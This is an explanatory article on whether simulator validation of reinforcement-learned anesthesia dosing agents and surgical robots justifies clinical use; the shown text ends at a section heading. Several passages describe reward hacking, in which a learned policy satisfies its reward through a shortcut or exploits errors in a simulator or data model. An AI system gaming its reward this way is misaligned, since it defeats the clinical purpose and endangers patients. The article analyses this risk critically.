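# Reinforcement-Learned Clinical Agents: Does Validation in Simulation Justify Use in the Operating Room?

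## What is a reinforcement-learned clinical agent, and what would it mean to validate one?

A reinforcement-learned clinical agent is a computer program that repeatedly observes a patient or a surgical scene and chooses an action, and that has learned how to choose by trial and error. Researchers have built such agents to set the pumps that keep patients unconscious, suggest treatments in intensive care and move surgical instruments. An untrained program makes terrible choices, so it usually practises in a simulator, a computer model of the patient, the tissue or the robot. Researchers describe tests in a simulator as in silico. Good results in silico show that an agent can manage the model, but not that it can manage a person on an operating table, and most of the difficulty lies in getting from the first to the second.

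### State, action, reward and policy

Propofol is a short-acting drug that anesthesiologists infuse into a vein to make patients unconscious and keep them that way. A patient given too little may become aware during surgery, while too much depresses breathing and circulation. Clinicians can judge the depth of anesthesia using the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor computes from brain waves. A reading near 100 indicates normal wakefulness, and 0 indicates a flat brain-wave trace. A typical target is between 40 and 60.

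Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, described an agent that controls the propofol pump. Every five seconds it reads the BIS and calculates the gap between the reading and its target, and how that gap has changed over the last 15 seconds. These two quantities make up the *state*, the only information the agent uses to choose an *action*, which is one of 15 infusion rates from zero to 6 ml per minute. The *reward* is a score given after each action, here the negative of the distance between the BIS and its target. With a target of 50, a reading of 62 gives a reward of −12 and a reading of 47 gives −3. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and reinforcement learning (RL) means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

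The words "over time" carry a lot here. The delay between a change in the infusion and its effect on consciousness can exceed two minutes, and the pump can add propofol but cannot take it out. A generous dose may look harmless now and cost a great deal shortly afterwards. RL deals with this by valuing a state according to all the rewards that should follow from it. In the notation that Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, use for the field as a whole, the value of state *s* under a policy is

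*V*(*s*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

where E means the average over everything that might happen, each *r* is the reward at one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A companion quantity, *Q*(*s*, *a*), gives the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well from then on. An agent with good estimates of *Q* needs only to pick the action with the highest one.

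It gets those estimates by trying things. In Q-learning, the method behind the propofol agent, the program takes an action, sees the reward *r* and the new state *s′*, and corrects its old estimate a little:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent has just learned the action was worth and its previous estimate. The learning rate α sets the fraction of this difference that the agent adds to that estimate. The agent must also explore by occasionally taking an action it does not currently rate highest, or it would never find out about better ones.

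Once the agent runs the pump, it forms a *closed loop* with the patient, in which each dose changes the patient's condition and the agent then responds to that change. This makes such systems harder to test than a program that reads X-rays, where a mistake on one image does not alter the next. A poor dose leaves the patient in a new condition, possibly one that was rare in the agent's training.

The reward also needs checking, because it is the only thing the agent learns to improve. The propofol reward penalizes anesthesia that is ten BIS points too deep as much as anesthesia that is ten points too light. It omits blood pressure, so a dose that held the BIS on target while the patient's pressure fell would score perfectly. Work on surgical robots has the same weakness. In *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026) describe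 reward hacking as a persistent vulnerability of the method, in which a policy satisfies the mathematical reward through a shortcut that defeats the clinical purpose.

### Three families of agent, and three ways to learn

The propofol agent is one of the *drug-dosing controllers*, which act every few seconds or minutes on a small number of measurements. Pharmacologists have equations for how common anesthetics spread through the body and what they do there (PK/PD models, for pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics), so developers can build a usable simulator. *Treatment recommenders* for intensive care act less often. They use a patient's current condition and history to propose a sequence of decisions, such as which treatment to give, at what dose and when to reassess. Yu and colleagues point out that an accurate model of the body's response to treatment may be difficult or even impossible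 to build, which is largely why these agents rely on hospital records. *Surgical robots* take in camera images and instrument positions and output movements. Their simulators have to reproduce soft tissue that stretches, tears and slips.

The main advantage of learning in a simulator is the amount of practice it allows. Moore and colleagues ran 50 million practice episodes of 5,000 simulated seconds each, or nearly 8,000 years of anesthesia, in about a week on a desktop computer. However, the agent learns only about the patients the model simulates.

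*Offline RL* instead learns from a fixed set of past records, with no new trials. This is possible because some algorithms, including Q-learning, can learn the value of one policy from data that a different policy produced, which is called off-policy learning. The records come from real people, but they show only what clinicians did. If an agent comes to favor a dose no clinician ever gave, the data contain nothing to correct it. Some developers therefore keep the learned policy close to clinical practice. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* (Zarei and Torgerson, 2025) describes one such method for propofol, policy-constrained Q-learning, which builds dosing limits into offline training.

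*Imitation learning* copies demonstrations and uses no reward, so it is not RL, but it produced one of the best-known results in surgical autonomy. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that their robot, SRT-H, had learned from videos of surgeons and then completed a 17-task sequence of gallbladder removal on eight out of eight organs outside the body. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, still classed the work as preclinical more than a year later. The result is good evidence of what a learned policy can do with real tissue, but much weaker evidence on whether skills learned by trial and error in a simulator carry over to real tissue.

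### Kinds of evidence, by closeness to the patient

Developers can test an agent in seven kinds of setting, and each leaves something out.

| Setting | What happens there | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The policy acts on a computer model, as often as anyone likes | Whatever the modelers did not know or did not build in |
| Past records | Analysts estimate how the policy would have done, using decisions that others made | The patient's response to the agent's own choices, since nobody carried them out |
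| Bench model | A real robot or pump works on an artificial stand-in | Living biology |
| Ex vivo tissue | A robot works on tissue or organs removed from the body | Bleeding, the movement of a living body, and complications |
| Live animal | The agent acts on a living body | Human anatomy, human disease and human responses to drugs |
| Healthy volunteer | The agent acts on a person who is not having an operation | Illness, old age, other medication and the surgery itself |
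| Surgical patient | The agent acts during a real operation | Events too rare for the trial to contain, and patients unlike those enrolled |

These settings are ordered by how closely they resemble surgery on a patient, which is not quite the same as the strength of the evidence they provide. Fifteen volunteers are closer to a surgical patient than a thousand simulated cases are, but they are unlikely to reveal a problem that affects one person in a thousand. Some agents also skip settings. Researchers can test a robot's cutting on a gallbladder in a dish, but they can't anesthetize tissue in a dish, so an agent that doses anesthetics has fewer intermediate tests between simulation and a living body.

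The propofol agent's formal testing went straight from simulated patients to people. Moore and colleagues recruited 15 healthy volunteers, none older than 26. Instead of making an incision, they applied a tetanic stimulus, a painful burst of electrical pulses, to each volunteer's thigh. This was a sensible early human test, but it left out nearly everything that makes anesthesia difficult in a sick 75-year-old.

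Zarei and Torgerson reviewed 26 publications on machine-learned anesthesia and found that most relied on simulation or retrospective data, with few prospective tests in patients. Shahid and colleagues collected 220 studies of learning methods in surgical robotics, only seven of which compared the same skill in simulation and on a physical system. They found no report of a reinforcement-learned policy operating autonomously in a living person.

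### What "validated" can mean

Moore and colleagues write that volunteers took part after the agent "was validated in simulation". The phrase is common in this literature and can refer to three claims that need quite different support.

One claim is that the software does what its designers intended. The propofol agent did so in simulation, where its median scores across 1,000 patients with varied bodies and drug responses met the limits the team had set beforehand.

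Another is that the simulator resembles reality. The team acknowledged that before the study, nobody had checked the accuracy of its model of how patients differ, so the good scores permitted no definite conclusion about real patients. A policy can perform flawlessly in an inaccurate simulator, and testing it on more simulated patients won't expose the error because they all share it.

The last claim is that patients do better. Even perfect control of the BIS in real people would not establish this, because the BIS is an imperfect sign of unconsciousness and unconsciousness is only one part of a good anesthetic. Moore and colleagues note that no study had tied particular values of their control scores to better clinical outcomes. An agent that halves the average distance from the target BIS may therefore leave patients no better off. Only a comparison of outcomes, such as awareness, complications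 or recovery, can show whether patients benefit.

### Degrees of deployment

The amount of evidence needed depends on what the agent will be allowed to do. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022) draws on an International Electrotechnical Commission technical report that breaks autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Dividing those functions between person and machine gives three broad degrees of deployment.

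With *advice*, the program suggests an option and a clinician decides whether to carry it out. A bad suggestion does harm only if somebody follows it, so the evidence has to include how clinicians respond to bad suggestions, which a simulator without a clinician in it can't show. With *action under supervision*, the program selects and executes while a clinician watches and can intervene. Safety then depends on whether the clinician can notice a mistake and correct it in time. A supervisor who spots a propofol overdose can stop the pump and support the patient's breathing and blood pressure, but must wait for the body to clear the drug. With *action alone*, nobody is watching to catch errors, so the evidence has to cover rare cases as well as the usual ones.

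Surgical robotics has a finer scale, from level 0 (no autonomy) to level 5 (full autonomy). *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applied such a scale to 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. It placed 86% at level 1, where the machine assists and the surgeon operates. Three reached level 3, conditional autonomy: iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0, TSolution One and ARTAS iX. These levels are not assigned consistently, though. TSolution One mills bone for joint replacements, and *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) puts robots that mill bone at level 4. A plain account of who can stop the machine, and how quickly, is more useful than its level.

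### Who is in control in 2026

Gumbs and colleagues class most robotic surgery as telemanipulation, entirely under the surgeon's control. On da Vinci systems, for example, Nordqvist explains that the surgeon moves the camera and tools from a console and remains responsible for the procedure.

They also point to exceptions that long predate learned policies. Lasers reshape the cornea, robots mill bone and radiosurgery machines deliver planned doses of radiation to the brain, all under supervision but without anyone holding the tool. Pacemakers act on the heart for years without a clinician controlling them. But the surgical machines follow programmed sequences that engineers can inspect step by step, and a pacemaker performs a narrow task, so medicine's acceptance of these devices is weak support for a policy learned from millions of simulated trials.

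In anesthesia, the clinician usually sets a target and the machine works toward it. In *ANESTHESIOLOGY® 2026*, a TopMedTalk podcast episode from an October 2026 conference, the Houston anesthesiologist Shahid Ali described end-tidal control, which is now available in the United States. The clinician chooses a concentration of inhaled anesthetic suited to the patient's age, and the machine adjusts the vapor and gas flow. The automation disengages when conditions become unsafe. Target-controlled infusion, in which a pump uses a population model to reach a chosen drug concentration, is common in other countries but lacks FDA approval.

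Closed loops also exist for intravenous drugs. *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* (2025) reports a randomized trial in 79 relatively healthy patients, in which a robotic system from Nihon Kohden adjusted propofol, an opioid and a muscle relaxant during general anesthesia. Many closed loops involve no learning and use a PID controller, a formula that computes the dose from the current error, its accumulation and its rate of change. According to *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* (2026), an anesthetist must supervise any closed-loop algorithm. When Zarei and Torgerson surveyed machine-learned dosing in late 2025, they found it mostly in feasibility pilots, early trials and research workstations, and hardly at all in routine care.

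*FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the FDA had published 50 pages of draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices and had scheduled a workshop for December 2–3 on robots with autonomous or remotely operated functions.

Whether validation in simulation justifies use in the operating room depends on the inference, the use and the risk. The inference runs from a score in a particular simulator to a claim about particular patients. The agent may display suggestions on a screen, control a pump while an anesthesiologist watches, or control it unsupervised. The risk depends on what happens to the patient if the inference is wrong, and on whether anyone could correct the error in time. Moore and colleagues used their simulated scores to support only about an hour of closely watched sedation in healthy young adults. The same scores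 would be weak support for leaving the agent unsupervised with a frail patient during heart surgery.

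## How does an agent learn to dose a simulated patient?

The propofol agent practised on a simulated patient made up of a short chain of equations. The equations take an infusion rate, calculate where the drug has gone in the body, and use that to produce a BIS reading.

### From the pump to the brain

Moore and colleagues started from the Schnider model, which divides the body into three compartments. The pump delivers propofol into the central compartment, which roughly corresponds to the blood. From there the drug moves into a rapid compartment, standing for tissues that take it up quickly, and a slow one, and it can return from both. If *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are the amounts of drug in the central, rapid and slow compartments, and *u* is the infusion rate, then

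d*A*₁/d*t* = *u* + *k*₂₁*A*₂ + *k*₃₁*A*₃ − (*k*₁₀ + *k*₁₂ + *k*₁₃)*A*₁

d*A*₂/d*t* = *k*₁₂*A*₁ − *k*₂₁*A*₂

d*A*₃/d*t* = *k*₁₃*A*₁ − *k*₃₁*A*₃

Each *k* is a rate per minute, and its two digits show which way the drug moves, so *k*₁₂ is the rate from the central compartment to the rapid one. *k*₁₀ is the rate of metabolism, the only way drug leaves the body in this model. All these rates depend on the patient's height, weight, sex and age. Dividing *A*₁ by the volume of the central compartment gives the concentration in the blood, *C*₁. *Pharmacokinetics*, a page in the Python Anesthesia Simulator's manual, calls the compartment approach a "crude simplification of reality". The approach treats the drug as evenly mixed within each compartment, which doesn't happen in a real body.

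Under these equations, too much propofol is hard to undo because the rapid and slow compartments keep returning drug to the blood after the pump stops and *u* is zero. After hours of deep anesthesia, these compartments hold a lot of propofol, so the anesthesia lightens slowly. Moore's agent receives only the BIS error and its recent change, so it can't distinguish a patient whose compartments are full from one whose compartments are nearly empty.

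Propofol acts in the brain, and the effect lags behind the concentration in the blood. Modelers represent the lag with a fourth, imaginary compartment called the *effect site*. In the form that Python Anesthesia Simulator's *Pharmacodynamics* gives, its concentration *C*ₑ follows

d*C*ₑ/d*t* = *k*ₑ₀(*C*₁ − *C*ₑ)

The constant *k*ₑ₀ sets how fast the drug concentration in the brain approaches that in the blood. Moore and colleagues set it at 0.17 per minute, which means that if the blood concentration is held steady, the gap between them halves about every four minutes. They used this one constant for both the body's delay and the BIS monitor's. Newer simulators can add a separate delay to the BIS. One formula in Python Anesthesia Simulator puts this delay at 15 + e^(0.0517 × age) seconds, or about 18 seconds for a 21-year-old and 63 for a 75-year-old. Another adds up to two minutes when the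 brain-wave signal is poor.

The last link turns the effect-site concentration into a BIS value. For a single drug, the usual choice is an S-shaped curve, the Hill function:

BIS = BIS₀ − *E* × *C*ₑʰ / (*C*₅₀ʰ + *C*ₑʰ)

BIS₀ is the reading before any drug, *E* is the largest possible drop, *C*₅₀ is the concentration that produces half of that drop, and *h* sets the steepness. Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020), in *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their generic patient a *C*₅₀ of 2.5 and an *h* of 5. Raising that patient's concentration from 2 to 3 increases the effect from 25% to 71% of its maximum, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only six percentage points. The effect of an extra milligram therefore depends heavily on how deeply unconscious the patient already is. Moore and colleagues got their curve by fitting a small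 neural network to the median response of 18 young, healthy volunteers.

### The same dose in three patients

To show how much *k*ₑ₀ matters, Moore and colleagues gave one simulated patient the same bolus (a single quick dose) three times and changed only that constant. At 0.1275, the BIS fell to a minimum of 76.5 after 2.83 minutes. At 0.17, it fell to 64.3 after 2.58 minutes, and at 0.2125, it fell to 54.4 after 2.42 minutes.

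Only the last of these readings lies inside the usual 40 to 60 range for general anesthesia. A patient at 76.5 is well above that range and might still be aware if surgery began. The patients' charts don't distinguish them beforehand because their age, weight, height and sex are identical, and the timing of the peak differs by only 25 seconds. Anyone choosing the dose therefore has to give some propofol, watch the response and adjust. If a patient responds slowly, the controller can mistakenly give more because the reading is still too high, even though the first dose is still on its way to the brain.

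The three values span 25% on either side of 0.17, the same range as the agent's training patients. Real people vary more. Even among the 18 healthy volunteers in the study that supplied the 0.17, individual values ranged from 0.08 to 0.25.

### Filling in the table

Moore's agent stores its estimates of *Q*, the long-run value of a dose in a given state, in a table. It has two inputs, the BIS error and the change in that error. A step called fuzzy classification gives each input three grades between 0 and 1, for how far it counts as negative, near zero or positive, so a moderate error can be partly "near zero" and partly "positive". The team added this step after pilot studies in volunteers, in which BIS had oscillated around the target. Heavy smoothing of the noisy BIS signal had apparently made the existing lag worse. Each of the six grades is divided into ten bins, so the table has a million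 entries for each of the 15 infusion rates. These rates are closely spaced at the low end (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 ml per minute) and more widely spaced toward 6.

The agent learns by correcting those entries. Suppose the table puts the value of some dose at −30. The agent gives that dose and ends up 12 BIS points off target, for a reward of −12, in a new state whose best option has a value of −20. With the team's discount γ of 0.69, the new estimate is −12 + 0.69 × (−20) = −25.8, which is 4.2 higher than the old one. At the starting learning rate α of 0.2, the agent moves the entry a fifth of the way toward the new estimate, to −29.16. The team used Q(λ), a faster version of Q-learning that also applies part of each correction to the earlier doses that led up to it.

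The corrections average out to zero once the table satisfies the Bellman equation:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

*Preparing for the next pandemic*, a study of RL for controlling inflammation in simulated patients, uses the same equation. During training, the simulator supplies every next state *s′* in the average, so the finished table describes the best doses under the simulator's model of propofol's effects.

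Every practice episode simulated the same man, aged 21, 170 cm tall and weighing 75 kg. At the start of each episode, the program randomly set *k*ₑ₀, the BIS target and the amount of drug already in each compartment, but it did not show *k*ₑ₀ to the agent. These random starts forced the agent into states that a competent policy would seldom reach. The agent also made one choice in a hundred at random. Whenever the policy stopped changing much, the program halved α, and training ended once α fell to 0.00001 or less.

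The agent's γ is 0.69 and each step lasts five seconds, so a reward one minute away counts for only 0.69¹², or about 1%, of an immediate one. An infusion of propofol takes 2.7 minutes on average to reach its peak effect, so the agent gives almost no weight to an overshoot that far ahead. Presumably it relies on early signs, such as a BIS that has begun to fall fast, which would explain why the second input matters so much.

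### A thousand variations on one patient

For the test, Moore and colleagues made 1,000 simulated patients who differed from the young man in the training set. They varied age, sex, height and weight, varied *k*ₑ₀ again, and then disturbed the BIS itself:

measured BIS = ideal BIS + fixed shift + passing disturbance + noise

The fixed shift made a patient more tolerant of propofol or more sensitive to it, and also represented constant pain from surgery. Temporary disturbances had random times, strengths and durations. Four in five raised the BIS, as an incision might, and the rest lowered it, as an opioid might. The noise had a standard deviation of three BIS points. Each simulated patient was anesthetized for 240 minutes, with BIS targets of 40, 50 and 60 in random order.

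The scoring follows a convention in anesthesia research. At each moment the *performance error* is

PE = 100 × (BIS − target) / target

so a BIS of 55 with a target of 50 is an error of 10%. For each patient, the median of these errors shows bias. The median of their sizes, ignoring the sign, is the *median absolute performance error*, which shows how far off target the patient typically was. Moore and colleagues set limits for these and four other measures, aiming to beat three earlier closed-loop studies.

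| Measure | What it captures | Limit | Median result in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median performance error | A lean above or below the target | ±5% | −0.17% |
| Median absolute performance error | Typical distance from the target | 7.5% | 3.33% |
| Wobble | Typical swing around the patient's own bias | 5% | 3.30% |
| Divergence | Growth of the error over time | ±0.001% per hour | 0.001% per hour |
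| Root-mean-square error | Distance from the target, with big misses counting extra | 5 BIS points | 2.79 BIS points |
| Controlled | Share of readings within 5 points of the target | At least 80% | 82.4% |

At a target of 50, the median absolute error of 3.33% is less than two BIS points, but a median doesn't show how bad the worse half of the readings are. A patient who was dangerously deep for 40% of an operation could still have a low median error. The last row is more informative because it shows that nearly 18% of readings, or about ten and a half minutes in every hour, were more than five points off. Some of that is noise rather than bad dosing, since the noise the team used would by itself push roughly one raw reading in ten that far out. The scores also leave out induction, when the patient first goes under, because clinicians tolerate overshoot then for the sake of speed. The agent's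 reward instead favors approaching the target slowly, with little overshoot.

The test deserves some credit for going beyond the training. The agent had trained on one simulated patient without surgical disturbances, and it coped with a thousand simulated patients that had them. However, the same team wrote both the patient model and the disturbances.

### A neural network in place of the table

Adding an input with ten bins would make Moore's table ten times as large. The agent that Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown described in 2020 replaces the table with a neural network of 898 adjustable weights. The network has four inputs: the error in the patient's measured level of unconsciousness, the change in that level over 30 seconds, the target level, and a forecast of how the effect-site concentration will change in the next 30 seconds if the pump stops.

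The agent was trained with the cross-entropy method. The program draws a random patient, runs 16 simulated cases on that patient, and keeps the best 30%. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make the doses in those cases more likely, and draws another patient. Ages ranged from 18 to 90, body weights from 50 to 100 kg, and *C*₅₀ from 2 to 6. *k*ₑ₀ again varied by up to 25% either side of 0.17. Varying the simulator's settings in this way is called domain randomization, and it is meant to keep the policy from depending on any one of them.

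In 1,000 test cases, the agent's median absolute performance error was 1.7%, against 3.4% for a conventional PID controller. The agent was at least 5% off target 6.0% of the time, and the PID controller 12.4%. But the comparison favored the agent because it had trained on the whole range of patients, while the team used a rule of thumb to tune the PID controller only on the generic patient. Schamberg and colleagues acknowledged that better tuning might have improved the PID controller's performance.

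Two years later, Schamberg, Badgeley and colleagues (2022) published a successor, *Continuous action deep reinforcement learning for propofol dosing during general anesthesia*. It used an actor-critic design, in which one network (the actor) sets the infusion rate and another (the critic) estimates how favorable the patient's state is. The team again randomized the simulated patients. The median absolute performance error was 1.9% ± 1.8 for the agent and 3.1% ± 1.1 for a PID controller. The agent was closer to target in the typical case, but its accuracy varied more between cases. The difference of 1.2 percentage points is also tiny in practice. At a BIS target of 50, it would be 0.6 of a BIS point, a fifth of the standard deviation that Moore and colleagues had assumed for measurement noise.

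MIT News' *Research advances technology of AI assistance for anesthesiologists* describes three versions of the agent, each trained with a different reward. The version with no penalty for the drug itself sometimes gave too much, the version penalised only for overdosing sometimes gave too little, and the version with a small penalty for every dose worked best. All three practised on the same kind of simulated patient, so the differences in their dosing came from small changes to the reward.

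### Why nine real cases were not a closed-loop test

The team then tested the version penalized for the amount of drug it gave on records from nine real operations. They fed it the patients' recorded levels of unconsciousness and compared its recommended doses with those the anesthesiologists had given. The two matched closely in most cases from the time patients were unconscious until they no longer needed the drug.

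This check used real, irregular brain-wave data, and an agent that recommended absurd doses would have failed it. But no patient received the doses the agent recommended. Suppose that at minute 20 it recommends 20% less propofol than the anesthesiologist gave. In a closed loop, the patient's anesthesia would begin to lighten, and the agent would have to detect the change and correct it. In the recording, the patient stays on target because the anesthesiologist gave the full dose. At minute 21 the agent again receives data from a well-controlled patient, and this continues until the end of the case. Small errors can't build up, and the agent never has to deal with their consequences.

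Agreement was also fairly easy to get. For most of a routine operation, a good anesthesiologist keeps the patient near the target, where a steady maintenance rate is the obvious choice. The hard moments are few, so they have little effect on a comparison over the whole case. MIT News reports that the agent adjusted its dose as often as every five seconds, while the anesthesiologists typically adjusted theirs every 20 to 30 minutes. This kind of comparison also cannot show that the agent is better than the clinician, because any improvement on the recorded dose would count as a disagreement.

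### Simulator-trained agents in 2025 and 2026

Newer agents control more than one drug and more than the depth of anesthesia. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Personalized Automated Anesthesia Control* (2025) describes one that sets both propofol and remifentanil, a short-acting opioid, and is rewarded for stable blood circulation and low drug use as well as for controlling depth. It was trained and tested in AReS, the Anesthesia Response Simulator, which also models drug interactions and surgical stimulation. The agent performed only comparably to a PID controller tuned by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies good settings to find better ones. The agent had the broader task, so this isn't a failure, but it suggests that some of the earlier advantage over PID control came from poor tuning of the PID controllers.

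Hosseinirad's doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, *Automated multi-variable anesthesia* (2025), gave RL a smaller role. A predictive controller with safety limits sets the drug doses, and the RL agent only adjusts that controller's parameters during the operation. In AReS, a simulator that came out of the thesis work, this method anesthetized simulated patients faster than fixed parameters did and kept them steadier during surgical stimulation. The developers of AReS compared its output with clinical recordings from ten patients, and for most of them the typical error was no larger than the monitors' own. Moore's model of patient variability had been checked less thoroughly before its agent was tested in volunteers. A comparison with ten patients can show that AReS looks right for typical patients, but it provides little evidence about unusual ones.

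Other groups have replaced or supplemented the standard equations with patient data. *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning* (2023) calls data from PK/PD simulation "still not convincing" for clinical use, and its agent learned from patient records instead. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control* (2025) combines a PK/PD model with BIS, vital signs and past doses, on the grounds that equations based on age and weight can't fully capture how individuals differ.

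Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Precise and Collaborative Control of Anesthetics in TIVA* (total intravenous anesthesia), trained one agent to dose propofol and another to dose remifentanil. Their simulator was built on a random forest, a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They report that the two agents together used about half the total dose that clinicians did. This would be remarkable if it held in patients, but it deserves particular suspicion because a random forest predicts from the cases used to fit it. If clinicians rarely gave such low doses, the closest cases may be patients who were well anesthetized on more drug, and the forest may wrongly predict that the lower dose is enough. An agent rewarded for using less drug would quickly learn to exploit that error.

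### What is circular about it

*Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach*, a tutorial on RL for drug dosing, describes its propofol example as a theoretical study. The agent learns from experience generated by what the tutorial calls the true PK/PD model. The word "true" is fair in this setting because the equations fully define the simulated patient, but it would be a mistake to treat the agent's score as a forecast for a real person.

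Write *S* for a policy's score in the simulator and *P* for the score it would get in real patients. Then

*P* = *S* − (*S* − *P*)

The term in brackets is the sim-to-real gap. Simulating more patients makes the estimate of *S* more precise but doesn't reduce uncertainty about the gap. Training searches for the policy with the highest *S*, and a policy can reach a high *S* by exploiting a mistake in the model. The selected policy is therefore more likely than a randomly chosen one to have an *S* that overstates its performance on real patients.

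The test of Schamberg's 2020 agent is even more circular. The agent forecasts the effect-site concentration with a copy of the simulator's drug model, set to the generic patient. This forecast always has the right form in the simulator, even when its numbers are off, but it might not in a person. The reward and the final score both use the patient's true level of unconsciousness, which can be known without measurement noise only in a simulator. The test patients came from the same ranges used in training, so the test shows that the agent can handle new patients from the population it was trained on.

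Explaining the policy doesn't test the simulator against real patients either. For the 2025 agent trained in AReS, the researchers used SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a decision, and found that the agent's behavior agreed with the models AReS uses. This is reassuring about the learning, because the agent had picked up the relationships in the simulator rather than some accident of training. But an agent that had learned a wrong relationship from the simulator would pass the same check.

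How much this matters is debatable, because feedback can make up for an inaccurate model. A thermostat heats a room adequately without an accurate model of the walls, and an agent that responds to the measured BIS can correct for a patient who needs more propofol than the equations predict. Hosseinirad's thesis, which compared pharmacokinetic models, offers some support for this view. It found that the choice of model did little to reduce the variability a controller has to handle, and concluded that adaptive feedback is more worth pursuing than a perfect model. But if a better account of age and weight hardly narrows the differences between patients, then these models leave out much of what makes patients differ. *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models* (2025) adds that every model now used to steer infusion pumps is imperfect, and that a patient's handling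 of the drug can change considerably over short periods. Feedback can correct a steady error more easily than one that changes during the operation, and it can't correct anything if the BIS itself is misleading.

Simulation is more reliable for rejecting policies than for approving them. There is little reason to try an agent in a real patient if it oscillates or overdoses in an idealized one. A simulator can also test these agents harder than most of their headline scores reflect. Python Anesthesia Simulator, for example, has two formulas for the interaction of propofol with remifentanil and two for the delay in the BIS. A developer could train an agent on one pair and test it on the other, and a large drop in the score would show that the policy depended on the details of its equations. A small drop would be encouraging but not decisive, because the formulas rest on a limited number of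 experiments. The manual notes that few studies have examined the pharmacodynamics of anesthesia.

The circularity also affects Zarei and Torgerson's summary of the field, which concludes that machine-learned controllers outperformed PID controllers at holding the target and dosing precisely. Most of the studies behind that conclusion used simulations or old records, so it largely compares how well different programs control simulated patients.

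## What happened when learned dosing agents were tried on people?

Researchers have rarely let a learned agent influence the treatment of a person. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of offline RL in health care published between 2016 and 2026. Three included a prospective trial, in which researchers recruited patients and then used the agent in their treatment. Two tested the agent on simulated patients, and the other 45 relied entirely on old records. The 50 studies are a selection of relevant work, so the share with a prospective trial (6%) is only a rough guide to the field. The count also leaves out agents that learned in a simulator, such as the propofol agent that Moore's team tried on 15 volunteers.

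### Insulin, brain stimulation and incontinence

Only one of the three trials involved a drug. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built an agent that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. They used the records of 12,981 inpatients to fit a model of how a patient's blood glucose responds to treatment. They then trained the agent on that model, and also trained it to stay close to the doses physicians had given. The model was fairly inaccurate, with glucose predictions off by 2.1 mmol/L on average, about a third of the width of the target range (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L).

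Before the trial, the team compared the agent with 15 physicians on 40 past cases, using an expert panel's doses as the reference. The agent's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units of insulin, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for those with four to seven years' experience, and 0.95 for senior physicians. This suggests that the agent had learned to dose like a reasonably experienced doctor, but the comparison did not test whether the panel's doses were the best ones.

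In the trial, the agent guided the treatment of 16 inpatients for five days. Their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L between the first and last 24 hours, and their time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below the range stayed at just over 1%, and nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

The trial had no comparison group. The patients were admitted to control their glucose, and several days of hospital meals and specialist attention might have lowered it regardless of who chose the doses. Physicians also decided whether to follow each recommendation. They adopted 90.2%, which suggests they trusted the agent, but the ones they rejected may have included the worst. The trial therefore tested the agent together with its supervisors, and the results support using it as an adviser much more than letting it dose patients alone.

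*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested an agent that controls electrical pulses instead of a drug. In deep brain stimulation, implanted electrodes deliver pulses that relieve tremor and slowness of movement, normally at a fixed strength. Every two seconds, the agent chose a strength between zero and the patient's usual setting, based on a brain signal that tends to be stronger when the disease is poorly controlled. Its reward penalized both a strong signal and energy use.

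Four patients tried the agents at monthly clinic visits, in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes, with conventional stimulation between sessions. Between visits, the team retrained the agents on all the data recorded so far. The agents ran for about 15 hours in total, including time on smaller versions compressed to run faster. The agents used 20% to 55% less energy than conventional stimulation, and the difference was statistically significant in all four patients.

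The evidence that treatment worked equally well is much weaker. Most comparisons of symptoms, patient ratings and brain signals found no significant difference from conventional stimulation, and Gao and colleagues took this to mean that the two were similar. But with a handful of short sessions per patient, a test can easily miss a real difference. To show that the agent is no worse, researchers would have to decide beforehand how much loss of benefit is acceptable and then collect enough data to rule out a larger loss. Most comparisons with sessions where stimulation was switched off did show a difference, so the measures could detect a complete loss of treatment, but they might have missed a partial one.

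The third trial, published in February 2026, is a pilot feasibility study of a digital therapy for urinary incontinence after prostate removal. Frost and colleagues list it as using Q-learning on locally collected data. It concerns recovery after surgery, so it offers little guidance on how an agent would dose an anesthetic during surgery.

### Fifteen volunteers and an hour of propofol

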